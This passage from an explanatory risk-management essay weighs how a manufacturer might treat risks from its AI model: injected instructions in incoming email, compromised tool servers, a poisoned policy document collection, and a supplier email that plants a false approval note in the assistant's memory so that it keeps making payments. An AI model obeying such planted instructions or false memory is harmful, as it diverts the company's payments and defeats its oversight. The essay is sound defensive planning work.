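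Each line also needs a date and a way to judge success. "Vet the converter" has neither, so it could stay open for a year without anyone noticing. A better entry is "Procurement reviews the converter's code, description and data handling by 31 March, and disconnects it if the review is late", because the deadline and the consequence of missing it give the head of procurement a reason to start.

### Avoiding a use

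The manufacturer can avoid some of these risks more easily than others. It can't avoid planted instructions while the assistant reads mail from strangers, because reading that mail is most of the job. It can do without the converter much more easily. If the company handles 20 foreign invoices a week and a clerk needs three minutes to look up each rate, the work takes 52 hours a year and costs $2,080 at $40 an hour. Using a clerk removes the converter's server, its description and the data the company sends it, though the clerk may make mistakes too.

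A company can avoid one use of a system and keep the rest. For the document collection, it could stop the assistant from answering questions about approval limits and leave those limits to the accounting system. The assistant could still search the collection for less sensitive matters, such as how to file a travel claim.

### Sharing the loss

Contracts help mainly with tool servers, because there the company has a supplier to sign with. ISO/IEC 42001 calls for organisations to allocate responsibilities among themselves, their suppliers and other third parties, though they remain accountable. ETSI recommends seeking assurance that outside parties can deal with the risks they are responsible for. The manufacturer could ask the converter's owner for notice before any change to the tool description, help investigating incidents, and compensation for losses the server causes.

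The compensation may be small. If the converter costs $1,200 a year and the contract limits liability to one year's fees, the manufacturer can recover at most $1,200 of a diverted $8,800 payment. A small customer may not get better terms. The Cloud Security Alliance's *How to Assess and Treat AI Risks and Impacts with ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024) describes how StackAware, an OpenAI customer, judged that it lacked the leverage to negotiate its own separate system and accepted the risk that data might leak between customers. StackAware used OpenAI's indemnity to transfer some of the risk of copyright lawsuits. It accepted, avoided, transferred and mitigated different risks within a single management system, which suggests that different treatments don't by themselves require separate plans.

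The manufacturer can't sign such a contract with a fraudster who sends an email, and a forged payment policy is usually an internal matter, so insurance is the main way to share those losses. Before relying on it, the manufacturer should ask whether its policy covers payment fraud that deceives software rather than an employee, whether the policy excludes losses involving AI, and whether it requires a phone call to confirm new bank details.

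How an insurer counts events can matter as much as the policy limit. Suppose a policy has a deductible of $25,000 per event, and one planted instruction diverts ten payments of $8,800. The insurer pays $63,000 if it treats the $88,000 loss as one event, but nothing if it treats each payment as a separate event. The cause may also matter, because an outsider's email, a supplier's failure and an employee's forgery could fall under different policies. Recording the three causes separately in incident records would then help with a claim, even if the company covers them all in one treatment plan.

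### An example with invented figures

Suppose the manufacturer estimates its expected loss from each class, meaning the average yearly loss over many years. All the figures below are invented. The first control, limiting the assistant's privileges, works best against planted instructions that trigger forbidden actions, less well against a server that misuses data it legitimately receives, and hardly at all against a false answer that a clerk believes.

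| | Injection | Tool servers | Corpus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss | $120,000 | $150,000 | $90,000 | $360,000 |
| Reduction from privilege limits | 70% | 40% | 10% | – |
| Loss that remains | $36,000 | $90,000 | $81,000 | $207,000 |
| Reduction from the class's own control | – | 75% (vetting) | 70% (document controls) | – |
| Loss that remains | $36,000 | $22,500 | $24,300 | $82,800 |

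Privilege limits save $153,000 a year, more than the other two controls combined. A company that used only privilege limits would still expect to lose $207,000 a year, of which $171,000 would come from tool servers and the document collection. Adding server vetting saves another $67,500 and document controls another $56,700, which brings the expected loss down to about $83,000.

These figures support three kinds of control, but not necessarily three plans. A single plan with the same controls would leave the same $83,000 loss, as long as people carried them out. But if the security officer writes "vet tool servers" in a plan that procurement never reads, the remaining tool-server loss would be $90,000 instead of $22,500.

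### When one plan would be enough

A class needs its own control if that control saves more than it costs. Let L be the class's expected yearly loss, s the share that the common control removes, t the share of the remainder that the class's own control removes, and c the yearly cost of that second control. The second control is worth having when

t × L × (1 − s) > c

If vetting and document controls each cost $20,000 a year, both easily pay for themselves in the example. Vetting would stop paying for itself if privilege limits alone removed more than about 82% of tool-server losses, as would document controls if privilege limits alone removed more than about 68% of corpus losses. Above those levels, the manufacturer could save money by relying on one plan built around privilege limits.

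The company could plausibly reach the second threshold. The 10% figure for the corpus applies when the assistant gets its approval limit from the policy documents. If the accounting system enforced the limit instead, and that raised the figure to 70%, the corpus remainder would be $27,000, and document controls would save only $18,900. Restricting a folder to two editors probably costs far less than $20,000, so the company should still do it. But the company wouldn't need a separate budget and a yearly programme of tests.

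One plan would also be enough if the losses were small. If the expected tool-server loss were $40,000 instead of $150,000, privilege limits would reduce it to $24,000, and vetting would then save $18,000, which is less than it costs. One plan would also suit a company that has no outside tool servers, or one where a single person handles security, suppliers and finance.

The example also assumes that vetting works equally well on the losses that remain after privilege limits, but the two controls might stop many of the same attacks. If vetting stopped 75% of the original tool-server losses, including everything that privilege limits stopped, the remainder would be $37,500 rather than $22,500. With the same overlap for document controls, the total would be about $100,000 instead of $83,000. The example may also count some losses twice, since an email that installs a malicious tool server could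 fall into either class.

The estimates are the weakest part. Nobody publishes the attack rates needed to calculate them for a particular company, and very different risks can have the same average loss. An expected loss of $90,000 could mean a near certainty of losing about $90,000 each year or a 1% chance of losing $9 million. The larger loss might bankrupt the manufacturer, so its managers could reasonably pay for document controls to prevent it even if the formula showed no saving.

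### Duplicated work and attacks that cross classes

With separate plans, three owners may each pay for logging, reviews of the same permissions and a test of the same assistant. They may also leave gaps where each assumes that somebody else has acted. FINOS's mapping of risks to regulatory topics has a similar gap. Under cybersecurity and data protection, it lists MCP server compromise among eight risks, but the eight mitigations don't include the one written for MCP servers. A security team that read only this part of the mapping would miss the most relevant control for that risk.

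Attacks that move between classes are harder to handle. For example, a supplier's email could plant a false note of standing approval in the assistant's memory. The security officer, following their plan, looks for the email, which may be gone by the time the assistant uses the note. The head of finance checks the policy folder and finds it in order. Unless somebody is responsible for the assistant's memory, the note stays there and the assistant keeps making payments based on it.

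Groups of agents add to the problem. FINOS's *Multi-Agent Trust Boundary Violations* describes a compromised document-processing agent that passes false information to agents that approve loans. FINOS expects such incidents to need a coordinated response across several systems, and three unconnected plans would slow that response.

The best answer to these objections is to share controls across the risks but give each risk its own owner. The manufacturer would write one plan for the assistant, with a common part and a short part for each class of risk. Each shared control would have one named owner, because if three people all own the logs, each may leave them to the others. The security officer, the head of procurement and the head of finance would each accept the residual risk in their own part. Once a year they would run a joint exercise in which a planted email leaves a false note in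 the assistant's memory or adds a tool server.

A weakness of this arrangement is that each owner depends on controls that somebody else can change. If the finance-systems manager removed the privilege limits to save the clerks time, the expected loss in the example would rise from about $83,000 to $184,500, even with vetting and document controls still in place. None of the three risk owners would have changed anything. The plan should therefore require all three owners to agree before anyone gives the assistant new permissions.
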